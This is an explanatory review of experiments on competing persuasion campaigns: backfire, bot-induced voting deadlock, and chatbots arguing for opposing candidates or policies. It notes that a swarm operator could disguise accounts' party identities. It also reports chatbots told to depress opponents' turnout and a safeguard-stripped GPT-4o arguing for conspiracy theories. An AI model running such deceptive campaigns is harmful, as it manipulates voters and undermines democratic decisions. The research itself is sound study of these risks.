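Bail and colleagues couldn't identify what caused the Republican shift. Republicans may have been reacting to seeing more politics of any kind, or to the women and ethnic minorities whose messages the liberal account retweeted. Adding a group that followed an account from its own side would help to separate these explanations. The accounts also retweeted prominent partisans, who tend to hold more extreme views than ordinary voters. Participants might have reacted differently to the same opinion from a neighbour.

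### Moving towards people who disagree

Laboratory experiments without party labels did not find that opposing opinions generally push people away. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, asked 89 students in the Netherlands for their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, then showed them one other person's opinion at a time. The further apart the two opinions were, the further the student moved towards the other person. The estimates imply that students moved about 10 points towards someone 50 points away and 17 points towards someone 80 points away. Students who already agreed with the other person tended to move slightly away, perhaps to stay distinct, but repulsion by opponents would predict the reverse.

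A second experiment, with 100 students, tested whether disliking a partner makes people move away from that partner's opinion. In half of the conditions, students learned unflattering facts about their partner, such as a betrayal in a game or the choice to send an insulting message. After seeing their partner's opinion, 9% of students in these conditions moved away from it, compared with 7% in the others. On average, students still moved towards their partner's opinion, even when they disliked the partner. However, the unflattering facts lowered average liking only from 60 to 57 out of 100, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of strong hostility.

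Later research on factual corrections has also cast doubt on backfire. In a 2010 study, Nyhan and Reifler told conservatives that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and the conservatives became more convinced that it did. Wood and Porter tried to reproduce this with corrections on many issues in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016). According to Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), Wood and Porter found backfire in only one of the 36 versions of the experiment they ran.

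Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people with opposed views usually respond to an argument by moving in the same direction, and by similar amounts. In one experiment, participants read an article by the Republican senator Rand Paul supporting a flat income tax. On a seven-point scale, support rose by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats in an online sample, and by 0.52 and 0.29 among people who worked in and around policymaking. The gap between the parties grew slightly in both samples because Republicans moved further. People can therefore move in the same direction by similar amounts and remain as divided as before.

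Most effects in Coppock's experiments were smaller, around five percentage points, and a third to a half of the effect remained after ten days.

### Arguments from both sides

The classic evidence that balanced information polarizes people is a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read one report that it deters crime and another that it doesn't. Both groups said their original views had become stronger. But every student read both reports, so there was no comparison group, and the result relied on the students' own accounts of how their views had changed.

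Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment with 686 people and randomly varied which pair of reports each person read. Compared with two inconclusive reports, one report from each side raised belief in deterrence by 0.28 points among supporters of the death penalty and 0.30 points among opponents, on a seven-point scale. Only the increase among opponents was clearly different from zero, but their belief in deterrence would have fallen if the reports had pushed them away.

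Their experiment on the minimum wage is closer to a contest between campaigns. The 1,169 participants each watched two videos and then named their preferred minimum wage. The experiment had all four versions needed to test whether opposing messages cancel out.

| Videos | Average preferred wage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side (videos about routine legal requirements) | $9.23 | $2.77 |
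| Two against a higher minimum wage | $8.67 | $2.65 |
| Two in favour | $10.93 | $3.91 |
| One from each side (four different pairs) | $9.30 to $9.99 | $2.94 to $4.28 |

After one video from each side, the average was much closer to the first row than it was after two videos in favour. Guess and Coppock's estimates, which adjust for participants' earlier opinions and backgrounds, imply that hearing both sides raised the preferred wage by $0.60 among opponents of an increase, $0.46 among moderates and $0.49 among supporters. The two videos therefore didn't fully cancel out or drive opponents and supporters apart. The rise may partly reflect the dollar figures mentioned in the videos, since support for an increase, measured by a separate question, showed no such rise.

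The spread of opinion grew for one of the four pairs, to a standard deviation of $4.28. This can happen without anyone moving away from an argument, if some people respond to it more strongly than others.

A third experiment tested evidence about gun control shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when the issue was especially heated. Evidence against gun control reduced support for stricter laws by about seven percentage points among people who had favoured them. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects on supporters and opponents were in the direction the information supported, though fewer than half were statistically significant. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects several participant counts and estimates but leaves the conclusions unchanged.

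These are group averages, so a few individuals may still have moved away from what they read or watched. Guess and Coppock also suggest that messages might push people away where the two sides routinely insult each other. Their materials didn't include such insults.

### Party labels and distrusted sources

Coppock's claim about parallel movement applies to arguments and evidence, but not to group cues, which are signals about who supports a position. When people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republican voters usually become more favourable to it and Democratic voters less favourable. Two campaigns that mainly broadcast such cues could polarize an audience much as the geometric model predicts.

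Bail and colleagues' result may differ from the others because participants could often tell which party a message came from, since the accounts in their study retweeted named politicians and organizations. But Rand Paul's article also identified him as a Republican, and Democrats still moved towards his position. A party label on a long argument may matter less than a stream of short posts from recognizable opponents, but neither experiment tested this.

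In *Conversation Among Critics*, a 2023 discussion by Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, several political scientists questioned how often arguments reach people without such cues. John Sides pointed out that supporters of opposing parties have moved further apart on many issues over time, even though they shift in the same direction in survey experiments. Andrew Little replied that both findings can be true if each party's supporters see different information. If so, targeting can divide people even when the messages don't push anyone away.

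Campaigns can also attack the credibility of a rival's messengers. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a version of this attack with 2,144 Americans who held a belief most economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT had been trained on sources biased against their party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other side.

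Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale without the warning and by 0.86 points with it, a 28% smaller effect. People who saw the warning wrote more and argued back more, but on average they still moved towards the chatbot's position. The researchers found no clear difference for strong partisans or for people who particularly distrusted the other party. In other experiments, chatbots even moved voters towards a candidate they opposed.

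A rival campaign might therefore weaken a swarm by exposing it as partisan, without making the swarm's messages push people toward the other side. But the test used claims with expert support in a private conversation, and people may react differently when an opponent's accounts confront them in public.

One recent paper reports backfire from a chatbot. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), some participants said they were more committed to their original position after a chatbot appealed to values they opposed. This is weak evidence that the message pushed people away, because opinions vary between two measurements even when a message has no effect. An average shift away from the message, relative to a comparison group, would be much stronger evidence.

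Starnini and colleagues conclude that modelers who include backfire need to explain why it happens instead of assuming it. The experiments suggest one way, which is to make repulsion depend on signals of group identity and let arguments attract people on both sides. The operator of an AI persuasion swarm could exploit either response by choosing the accounts' identities. Accounts posing as members of the audience's own party would avoid the signals that repel people, while accounts posing as obnoxious opponents would send them.

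### Disliking opponents without moving away from them

People can move towards an opinion while liking the person who holds it less. In Takács and colleagues' first experiment, each point of disagreement lowered liking by about 0.3 points on a 100-point scale but increased movement towards the other person's opinion. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive after the warning, but it still changed their minds. Coppock argues that researchers who theorize about backfire often confuse these two reactions, inferring that a message failed or had the opposite effect because people say they dislike it.

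Bail and colleagues' experiment and Guess and Coppock's experiments measured opinions about policies. Participants could have come to dislike the other party more without these experiments detecting it.

Dislike could still divide opinions on policy later by changing whom people listen to. If each half of an audience mutes most accounts from the side it dislikes, and people move toward the average of the messages they still read, the two halves will grow further apart in their opinions, even though each message moves its readers toward the position it supports.

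## Voting games with stubborn bots on both sides

Rival campaigns can stop a group from reaching a decision even if nobody's preferences change. In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) tested this by paying 2,520 people to vote in small groups, some of which included bots that never changed their vote. The average vote was close to an even split both with no bots and with bots on both sides. But groups without bots reached a decision in 55% of games, while groups with bots on both sides never did.

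### The game

Each game had 24 places, 12 in a yellow party and 12 in a purple one. The researchers recruited players through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and assigned them to parties at random. For 240 seconds, players could change their vote whenever they liked. Their payment depended on the final count:

- $2 if their own party had more than 60% of the votes
- $0.50 if the other party had more than 60%
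- nothing if neither did (a deadlock)

A party needed 15 of the 24 votes to win, so even if it kept all its own members, it still needed three from the other side. The payments gave players a reason to vote for their own party, but also a reason to switch if they expected to lose. They had little other reason to favour either party, since most people have no preference between the two colours, according to *How Do Social Networks Shape Political Decision-Making?*, a University of Houston press release about the study.

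Each player saw only a continuously updated poll of a few others, and knew it was a sample. *Predicting Voting Outcomes in the Presence of Communities* (Bara, Lev and Turrini, 2022) lists estimates, based on Stewart and colleagues' games, of how often players voted for their own party after seeing each kind of poll.

| What the poll showed | Early in the game | Late in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Own party winning | 97.5% | 97.9% |
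| Deadlock | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Other party winning | 59.8% | 57.4% |

Only a poll that showed the other party winning persuaded many people to switch, and even then most stayed with their own party.

### Influence assortment and the influence gap

The researchers varied who appeared in whose poll. They measured the result with influence assortment, a score for how far players see their own party's members or the other party's. If Δᵢ is the share of player *i*'s poll that belongs to the player's own party, the score is

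*a*ᵢ = Δᵢ if Δᵢ is at least ½

*a*ᵢ = −(1 − Δᵢ) otherwise

The score jumps from positive to negative when the player's own party falls below half of the poll, because the formula assumes that the majority a player sees strongly influences that player. A party's influence assortment is the average score of its human members. The influence gap is one party's average minus the other's.

For example, take eight players in two parties of four. Each player sees three others, and three others see each player.

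| Players | Poll | Δᵢ | *a*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four yellow | Two yellow, one purple | 2/3 | +0.67 |
| Two purple | Two yellow, one purple | 1/3 | −0.67 |
| Two purple | Three purple | 1 | +1 |

Yellow's average is 0.67 and purple's is 0.17, so yellow has an influence gap of 0.5. The parties are the same size and every player has the same reach, but yellow leads in six of the eight polls. Half of purple's appearances in polls are in those of two players who see only purple. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts so that one party wastes many of its votes.

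### Results of the five conditions

In the baseline condition, each player saw three people from each party. The other four conditions raised influence assortment for one or both parties, either by rearranging the network or by adding bots in well-chosen positions. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | Average vote share | Games that ended in a decision |
|---|---|---|
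| No assortment | 48% (42–54%) | 55% |
| Network favours one party | 57% for that party (53–60%) | 45% |
| Both parties equally assorted | 51% (47–55%) | 15% |
| Bots for one party | 53% for that party (51–55%) | 18% |
| Bots for both parties | 50% (49–51%) | 0% |

Rearranging the network in one party's favour gave that party a larger share of the vote and more wins than its opponent. Six bots on one side also raised that side's vote share, but by less. That side also won more often than its opponent, though not by a statistically significant margin.

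Because the colours are interchangeable, these conditions cover the three cases needed to test for cancellation: no campaign, one campaign and two campaigns. Adding bots to the second side brought the average vote back to 50%, so the bots cancelled out in their effect on the average vote. They didn't cancel out in their effect on decisions, which were much rarer with bots on one side and never happened with bots on both.

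The results are consistent with 40 games with bots for one party and 20 games in each of the other conditions. With no decision in 20 games, the true share of games that reach a decision could still be as high as about 15%, although the researchers' model of voter behaviour predicted 1%.

### Fixed votes or changed behaviour?

Bots could cause deadlock simply because their votes never change, even if they have no effect on anyone else. How much this matters depends on the number of bots. Stewart and colleagues report six bots in the one-sided games, and their totals imply three per side in the two-sided games:

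1. The 120 games had 2,880 places. People filled 2,520 of them, which leaves 360 for bots.
2. Forty one-sided games with six bots each account for 240.
3. The remaining 120 bots, spread over 20 two-sided games, make six per game.

One figure caption gives 2,560 participants instead, which would mean two bots per side.

With three bots per side, a party that kept all its own votes still needed three more, but it could win them only from the other party's nine people, instead of 12. It needed 12 of the 18 human votes (67%), compared with 15 of 24 (63%) without bots. This handicap is fairly small. If every poll late in the game showed yellow winning, then at the average rates in the table of players' responses, yellow would get about 17 votes without bots and 16 with three bots per side, enough to win either way.

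The spread of results also suggests that most of the deadlock came from people staying with their own party rather than from the bots' own votes. In games without bots, the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points in the final vote share, or roughly three votes. If people had behaved the same way when evenly divided bots replaced a quarter of the voters, the standard deviation would have fallen to about 10 points. With bots on both sides, it was only about 2 points, or less than one vote.

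Bots may cause deadlock by reassuring their own side, without winning over any opponents. When a player's poll covers three people from each party, it shows the other side winning if just one of her party's three switches. If all three are bots, none will switch, so she never gets the signal that led other players to compromise.

Stewart and colleagues didn't include a condition in which the bots voted but appeared in nobody's poll. Such a condition would have measured the effect of the fixed votes directly.

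### Who gains from using bots

Stewart and colleagues describe a group-level dilemma. One party can gain an advantage by increasing its influence assortment, with bots or in other ways, which gives its rival a reason to do the same. If both do, neither has an advantage and the group deadlocks. Stewart and colleagues compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

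The comparison is less convincing for the players' payments. The significance tests imply that the party with the favourable network won eight of the nine decided games in its condition, and that the party with bots won five of the seven in its own condition. The table estimates the average payment per human player from these numbers, assuming that the parties won equally often in the symmetrical conditions.

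| Condition | Party with the advantage | Other party |
|---|---|---|
| Neither party assorted | $0.69 | $0.69 |
| Network favours one party | $0.83 | $0.30 |
| Both parties equally assorted | $0.19 | $0.19 |
| Bots for one party | $0.28 | $0.16 |
| Bots for both parties | $0 | $0 |

The favourable network raised the earnings of the party that had it. If the other party responded in kind, its own members' average would fall from $0.30 to $0.19, whereas a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma earns more by retaliating. Bots lowered a party's earnings even when the other party had none, because so many games ended in deadlock. If the party with bots had won all seven games that didn't end in deadlock, its members would have averaged only $0.35, about half of what they earned with no bots. These averages are rough, since most conditions had only 20 games.

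The dilemma is more realistic for campaign operators, whose goals may differ from those of the people they claim to represent. An operator who wants a larger vote share gains from using bots when the other side doesn't. So does an operator who mainly wants to stop the other side from winning, and for whom deadlock is a success even if their own supporters get nothing. When only one party had bots, its opponents won just 5% of games, compared with about 28% when nobody used bots.

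### What the payments and the short game leave out

The 60% threshold makes deadlock possible. In an ordinary two-candidate election, a candidate can win with just over half the votes, so bots on both sides couldn't prevent a decision in this way. The result is more relevant to bodies that need broad agreement, such as a legislature with a supermajority rule.

The payments also reward compromise, because players earn more if their party loses than if the vote ends in deadlock. Stewart and colleagues note that some people prefer deadlock to losing and would vote for their own party whatever the polls showed. When they gave 20% of voters this preference in simulations on larger networks, the influence gap still predicted which party benefited.

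A four-minute game is too short to show whether groups learn to avoid deadlock. Engle and Morsky (2024), in *The dynamics of strategic voting*, simulated 350 voters over 250 rounds. Some always voted for their own party, some voted with the majority of their neighbours, some voted against that majority to preserve gridlock, and others tried to predict the next majority from past results. After each round, voters could copy a neighbour's strategy. The population tended towards either broad agreement or lasting gridlock, depending on the strategies it started with. Agreement was more likely when one party was much larger, because members of the smaller party learned to vote with the majority and members of the larger party then copied them. Repeated voting may therefore help voters agree when one party is much larger, but it seems less likely to help when the parties are evenly matched, as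 in Stewart and colleagues' game.

Players in the game couldn't abstain either. *Consensus Formation and Change are Enhanced by Neutrality* (Sontag, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a neutral option can help a group form a consensus and later replace it. When people who disagree make each other neutral, fewer people hold firm positions, so chance changes can more easily produce a new majority. The researchers found the same pattern in a voting game with people. It isn't clear whether a neutral option would break a deadlock that bots maintain, since the bots would never use it.

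The influence gap may also predict votes less well in other networks. In Stewart and colleagues' simulations of large networks, where a few people had many more connections than the rest, it could shift the vote by up to 40% when the parties were equal in size. The researchers also found gaps in online US political discussions and in bill co-sponsorship in Congress and several European parliaments. But Bara and colleagues applied the same voting behaviour to networks of close-knit communities and found that the gap was only weakly correlated with the result (below 0.3) when the parties started equal. When party sizes varied, the initial number of supporters predicted the result better than the gap did.

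The bots in the experiment displayed only a colour and made no arguments, so the results show what AI persuasion swarms might achieve by misrepresenting how others intend to vote, not by changing anyone's beliefs.

### Later experiments with people

Later experiments have tested parts of this problem, but none described here places two opposed groups of bots among people. False information about others' choices can block agreement even when it favours neither side. *Bringing leaders of network subgroups closer together does not facilitate consensus* (Jones and Christakis, 2024) divided groups of 16 people into two teams that preferred different colours. Everyone had to choose the same colour within five minutes to earn a bonus, which was larger for the team that preferred that colour. Players were sometimes shown the wrong colour for a neighbour. Without these errors, 24 of 72 groups reached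 agreement. When each link had a 5% chance of being wrong at any moment, 18 did, and at 10%, nine did.

These errors were random, whereas a bot sends the same signal throughout. They still suggest that fake accounts could make agreement harder just by obscuring what other people want, and two campaigns would probably obscure it more than one.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested language-model agents instead of fixed bots. Over 40 rounds, randomly matched partners described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's descriptions. The researchers measured agreement by the similarity of the final descriptions. Compared with an all-human group, agreement was 8% higher when agents made up an eighth of the group, but 23% lower when they made up a third and 15% lower when they made up half. Agreement recovered when agents made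 up three-quarters of the group, largely because people adopted the agents' way of describing the shape.

The agents were not told to promote a particular description, but they started with similar vocabularies and changed less than people did. At intermediate numbers of agents, people and agents therefore behaved somewhat like two rival camps. When the researchers told agents in the one-third condition to keep their own wording, agreement fell by a further 10%. These stubborn agents also had more influence over the concepts in the final descriptions, relative to their influence over the vocabulary.

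Agents without a side to promote may instead help people converge. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026), people and language-model agents passed on and rewrote statements about whether red meat causes disease. After eight rounds, the variance of opinion was 0.45 in a network of people and 0.20 in one that was half people and half agents. But the researchers ran each of these networks only once, and asked everyone to write what the group would probably accept. In networks made up entirely of agents, the average variance was 0.36 with that instruction and 0.57 when the agents gave their own opinions. Agents' instructions may therefore matter as much as their number.

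Seeing agents argue with each other may also affect people's feelings, which voting games don't measure. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025), people who saw polarized exchanges between language-model agents reacted more emotionally and identified more strongly with their own group. A group that can compromise in a four-minute game about colours might find it harder to do so after weeks of such exchanges about a question its members care about.

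## AI chatbots and political adverts arguing for opposite sides

People who discuss politics with a chatbot usually move towards the side it argues for, and they tend to move further if they started out opposed to that side. Two equal AI campaigns could therefore bring an audience closer together if each reached the other's supporters, and might push it apart if each reached only its own. This is an inference from experiments in which each person heard one side. Very few researchers have exposed the same person to two opposed AI persuaders, so studies of human-run campaigns remain an important guide to how rival messages combine.

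### Rival campaigns run by people

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divides persuasion into steps. People have to receive a message, which depends on how closely they follow politics, and then accept it, which depends on whether it fits the values they already hold.

When leaders of both parties send the same message, the people who follow politics most closely tend to support it most, whichever party they prefer. When the leaders disagree, attentive liberals accept the liberal messages and resist the conservative ones, attentive conservatives do the reverse, and the two groups move apart. Zaller's main example is American opinion on the Vietnam War, which attentive liberals and conservatives both tended to support early on. By 1970, political leaders were divided, and attentive liberals had largely turned against the war while attentive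 conservatives had not.

In this account, rival campaigns polarize the people who pay most attention, even if no message repels anyone. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply the same two steps to chatbots, because a persuasive chatbot helps a campaign little if few voters will talk to it.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing messages in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). Participants read arguments about limits on urban growth or about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some read one side, some read both, and some saw one side's argument more often than the other's. Competition changed the arguments' effect but did not eliminate it, and an argument's quality mattered more than how often people saw it. Two AI persuasion swarms that post equally often might therefore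 still shift average opinion if one has better arguments.

In *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti compared neighbouring American counties that received different numbers of television adverts because they belonged to different media markets. Across the presidential campaigns of 2004 to 2012, the total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout, but an increase of one standard deviation in one party's advertising advantage raised that party's lead in vote share by about half a percentage point.

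If only the difference between the parties' advertising matters, two parties that advertise equally can both double their advertising without changing the result. But Spenkuch and Toniatti also found that the adverts worked largely by changing which party's supporters turned out. Equal advertising could therefore leave vote shares and total turnout unchanged while still changing who votes.

### Chatbots for Harris and Trump

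In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI chatbots that argued for opposing candidates in three national elections. In late summer 2024, they asked 2,306 Americans to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale. Each participant then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two candidates.

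The researchers told the chatbots what each person initially preferred and instructed them to be respectful and rely on facts. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the chatbots also had to try to make their own candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely.

The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters less, though published figures differ. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, puts the shift at 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, while Waldron (2026) puts it at 1.51 in the Cornell University article *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*.

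People who talked to a chatbot arguing for the candidate they already supported became only slightly more favourable towards that candidate, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In their commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

The effects were larger in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved a candidate's opponents about 10 points toward that candidate. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

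Waldron explains that the researchers randomized which side each chatbot took so that the experiments wouldn't shift opinion overall. This works only if the two sides' effects on average opinion cancel out. In the American experiment they only roughly cancelled out, because the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters more than the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters.

Partisans who talked to the other side's chatbot moved further than people who already agreed with it, although on Zaller's account they should have resisted it. One possible reason is that participants had to hold the conversation, whereas in an ordinary campaign many would never have received the opposing message. Another is that people who already rate a candidate near the top of the scale have little room to rate that candidate higher.

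### Who hears which side

The American results show how much the outcome depends on whom each campaign reaches. The table shows changes in support for Harris if Harris and Trump voters are equally numerous and each has one conversation. The calculation uses shifts of 3.9 and 2.3 points among opponents, and an assumed shift of one point among voters who already support the chatbot's candidate, because the published summaries describe that effect only as slight.

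| Whom both campaigns talk to | Trump voters | Harris voters | Gap between them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the other side's voters | +3.9 | −2.3 | −6.2 | +0.8 |
| Equal numbers of each | +1.45 | −0.65 | −2.1 | +0.4 |
| Only their own voters | −1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |

The average barely changes in any row, but the gap shrinks in the first two rows and grows in the last. With these figures, the gap grows only if each campaign holds more than about 76% of its conversations with its own voters. If chatbots moved opponents by 10 points, as in Canada and Poland, that threshold would be about 91%.

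Campaigns might well exceed those levels. People who open a party's chatbot probably tend to support that party already, and campaigns have good reason to contact their supporters to get them to vote. But the assumed one-point gain among supporters may be too high. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that they strengthened attitudes.

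If reinforcement is that weak, two campaigns that each talk to their own side would mostly leave the existing gap in place. They could still polarize an audience that would otherwise have moved closer together, because people don't hear the other side while they are listening to their own.

Targeting can also mean tailoring a message's wording to its reader, which seems to matter less. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), political messages that GPT-4 wrote using personal details about each reader were no more persuasive than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for customized messages or interactive conversations over a generic message.

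LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that, in a study of almost 77,000 people in Britain, special training and better instructions increased chatbots' persuasiveness much more than personal information did. The audiences that rival AI swarms choose may therefore affect polarization more than how well they personalize their arguments.

### A chatbot that argues both sides towards the middle

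*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested a setup close to the one in the first row of the table. A single chatbot gave liberals conservative-leaning arguments about American support for Ukraine and gave conservatives liberal-leaning ones. The goal was to move everyone to the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which stood for keeping support at its current level, whereas a partisan campaign tries to move people toward its own side.

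The experiment had 811 participants, none of whom had started at the midpoint. After a conversation of up to six minutes, the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative fell from 1.86 to 1.58 points, or 15%, but it didn't change in a comparison group. Most people kept their original opinion, so the narrowing came from a minority. A month later, in a follow-up survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study, those who had the conversation were still closer to the midpoint than the comparison group.

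The comparison group also talked to a chatbot about Ukraine, but Walter had instructed that chatbot to make people feel validated and leave more confident in their original view. It may have kept some people from changing their views, which complicates the comparison. But this short conversation, meant to reinforce people's opinions, did not push liberals and conservatives further apart, which is also relevant to campaigns that address their own side.

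The chatbot had less effect on hostility. People who had talked to it said they could better understand those with a very different opinion, but they didn't like those people more or feel that they shared more moral values with them.

In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with a plain list of the same arguments and with human persuaders, who could earn a $1 bonus if they succeeded. Participants moved towards the midpoint in all three groups, though the change was not statistically significant with human persuaders, and there was no clear difference between the groups.

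Every group in that experiment received persuasive messages. Because Walter had again excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, some of the movement could be chance variation in people's answers. The result still suggests that the arguments mattered more than the conversation. A swarm that posted the same arguments might therefore persuade people as well as a chatbot could, if people read the posts.

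### One person, two opposed chatbots

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a direct contest. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. The first of four experiments had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed.

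Belief in the theory started at about 55 on a 100-point scale. It rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for the theory and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against it. The difference in size between the two effects was within the range of chance, so the two sides were about equally persuasive on average.

Everyone who had heard the case for the theory then talked to a second chatbot that corrected the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started, so the two conversations didn't cancel out. The second conversation also had more effect than debunking had by itself, which would have left belief about 1.5 points above the starting level. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the standard version of GPT-4o, belief again ended below its starting level, this time by 3.2 points.

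Several features of the design favoured the second chatbot. The researchers told participants that the first chatbot had misled them. The second always spoke last and could rebut specific claims. The first had also raised belief, which left more room for the second to lower it. In a real contest, a campaign can accuse its rival of lying, but the rival can answer, and no trusted researcher settles the dispute.

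In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants whose chatbots always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% in a condition with balanced views and 33% of those whose chatbots reinforced their view. This fits the idea that hearing supporting arguments weakens the effect of opposing ones. But the study had only 83 participants, and it had no group without chatbots, so the 31% may include people who would have changed their answer anyway. People in the balanced condition may also have changed their opinion less often because they heard fewer opposing arguments.

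A proper test would repeat the four-way comparison from Guess and Coppock's minimum-wage experiment, using chatbots instead of videos and varying which side people heard first.

### When one side has the better persuader

Rivals may not have equally good AI, or any AI at all. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much such an advantage affects opinion. In three of their four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with a non-political chat.

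| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly selected online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. No experiment has tested whether the two sides' effects simply subtract, but if they did and each side talked to everybody once, a campaign using AI would come out four or five points ahead of one using elite debaters.

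The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in its conversations also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all types of persuader, that number was closely correlated with how far opinions moved.

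The researchers suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade people, and these imply different results when two campaigns compete. Two equally long lists of claims might cancel out if people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. But if a longer list just makes each person more likely to come across the one argument that appeals to them, people who heard both sides could move in different directions.

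AI was also especially good at persuading opponents. Among people who started out against the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. If both sides used AI and reached each other's voters, the two groups of voters would probably move closer together than they would with human persuaders.

### Differences between models and between sides

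*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI models with each other. In its second experiment, 6,157 Americans gave their views on a $15 federal minimum wage or on lower college fees for illegal immigrants. A chatbot then argued against whatever the person had said. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, in the share of people who took a given side.

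| Model | Arguing for the policy, to opponents | Arguing against the policy, to supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

All four models moved people on both sides towards the opposite view, as chatbots did in the Harris and Trump experiment. But the side a model argued for mattered more than which model it was. Even Grok 4, the least persuasive model, had a larger estimated effect arguing for these policies than any model had arguing against them, though the gap between Grok 4's effect and the largest effect against the policies is small enough to be chance. Two opposing campaigns with the same model and the same reach would probably have shifted average opinion towards the policies.

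The cause of the imbalance is unclear. The models may have argued the liberal side better, or people with conservative views on these issues may have been easier to persuade. Chen, Kalla and Le point out that they couldn't assign people's starting opinions at random, so the two columns cover different kinds of people.

Their earlier experiment, with 12,988 people, compared chatbots with campaign-style videos made by people. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and the video by 14. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was about 14 points, while the researchers estimated from an earlier study that a video's effect would have been six points. A campaign that used only traditional adverts would be at a clear disadvantage against an opponent that persuaded the same number of people to talk to a chatbot.

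Equal access to AI doesn't guarantee equal persuasion, because AI companies influence what their models will argue. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could favor one side in this way even if both campaigns used the best systems. Chen, Kalla and Le's second experiment showed little sign of this on ordinary policies, with only one recorded conversation in which Claude refused to argue its assigned side. But the imbalance can be large when the subject is a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, and Nasim and Fay's simulated proponent similarly refused to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism.

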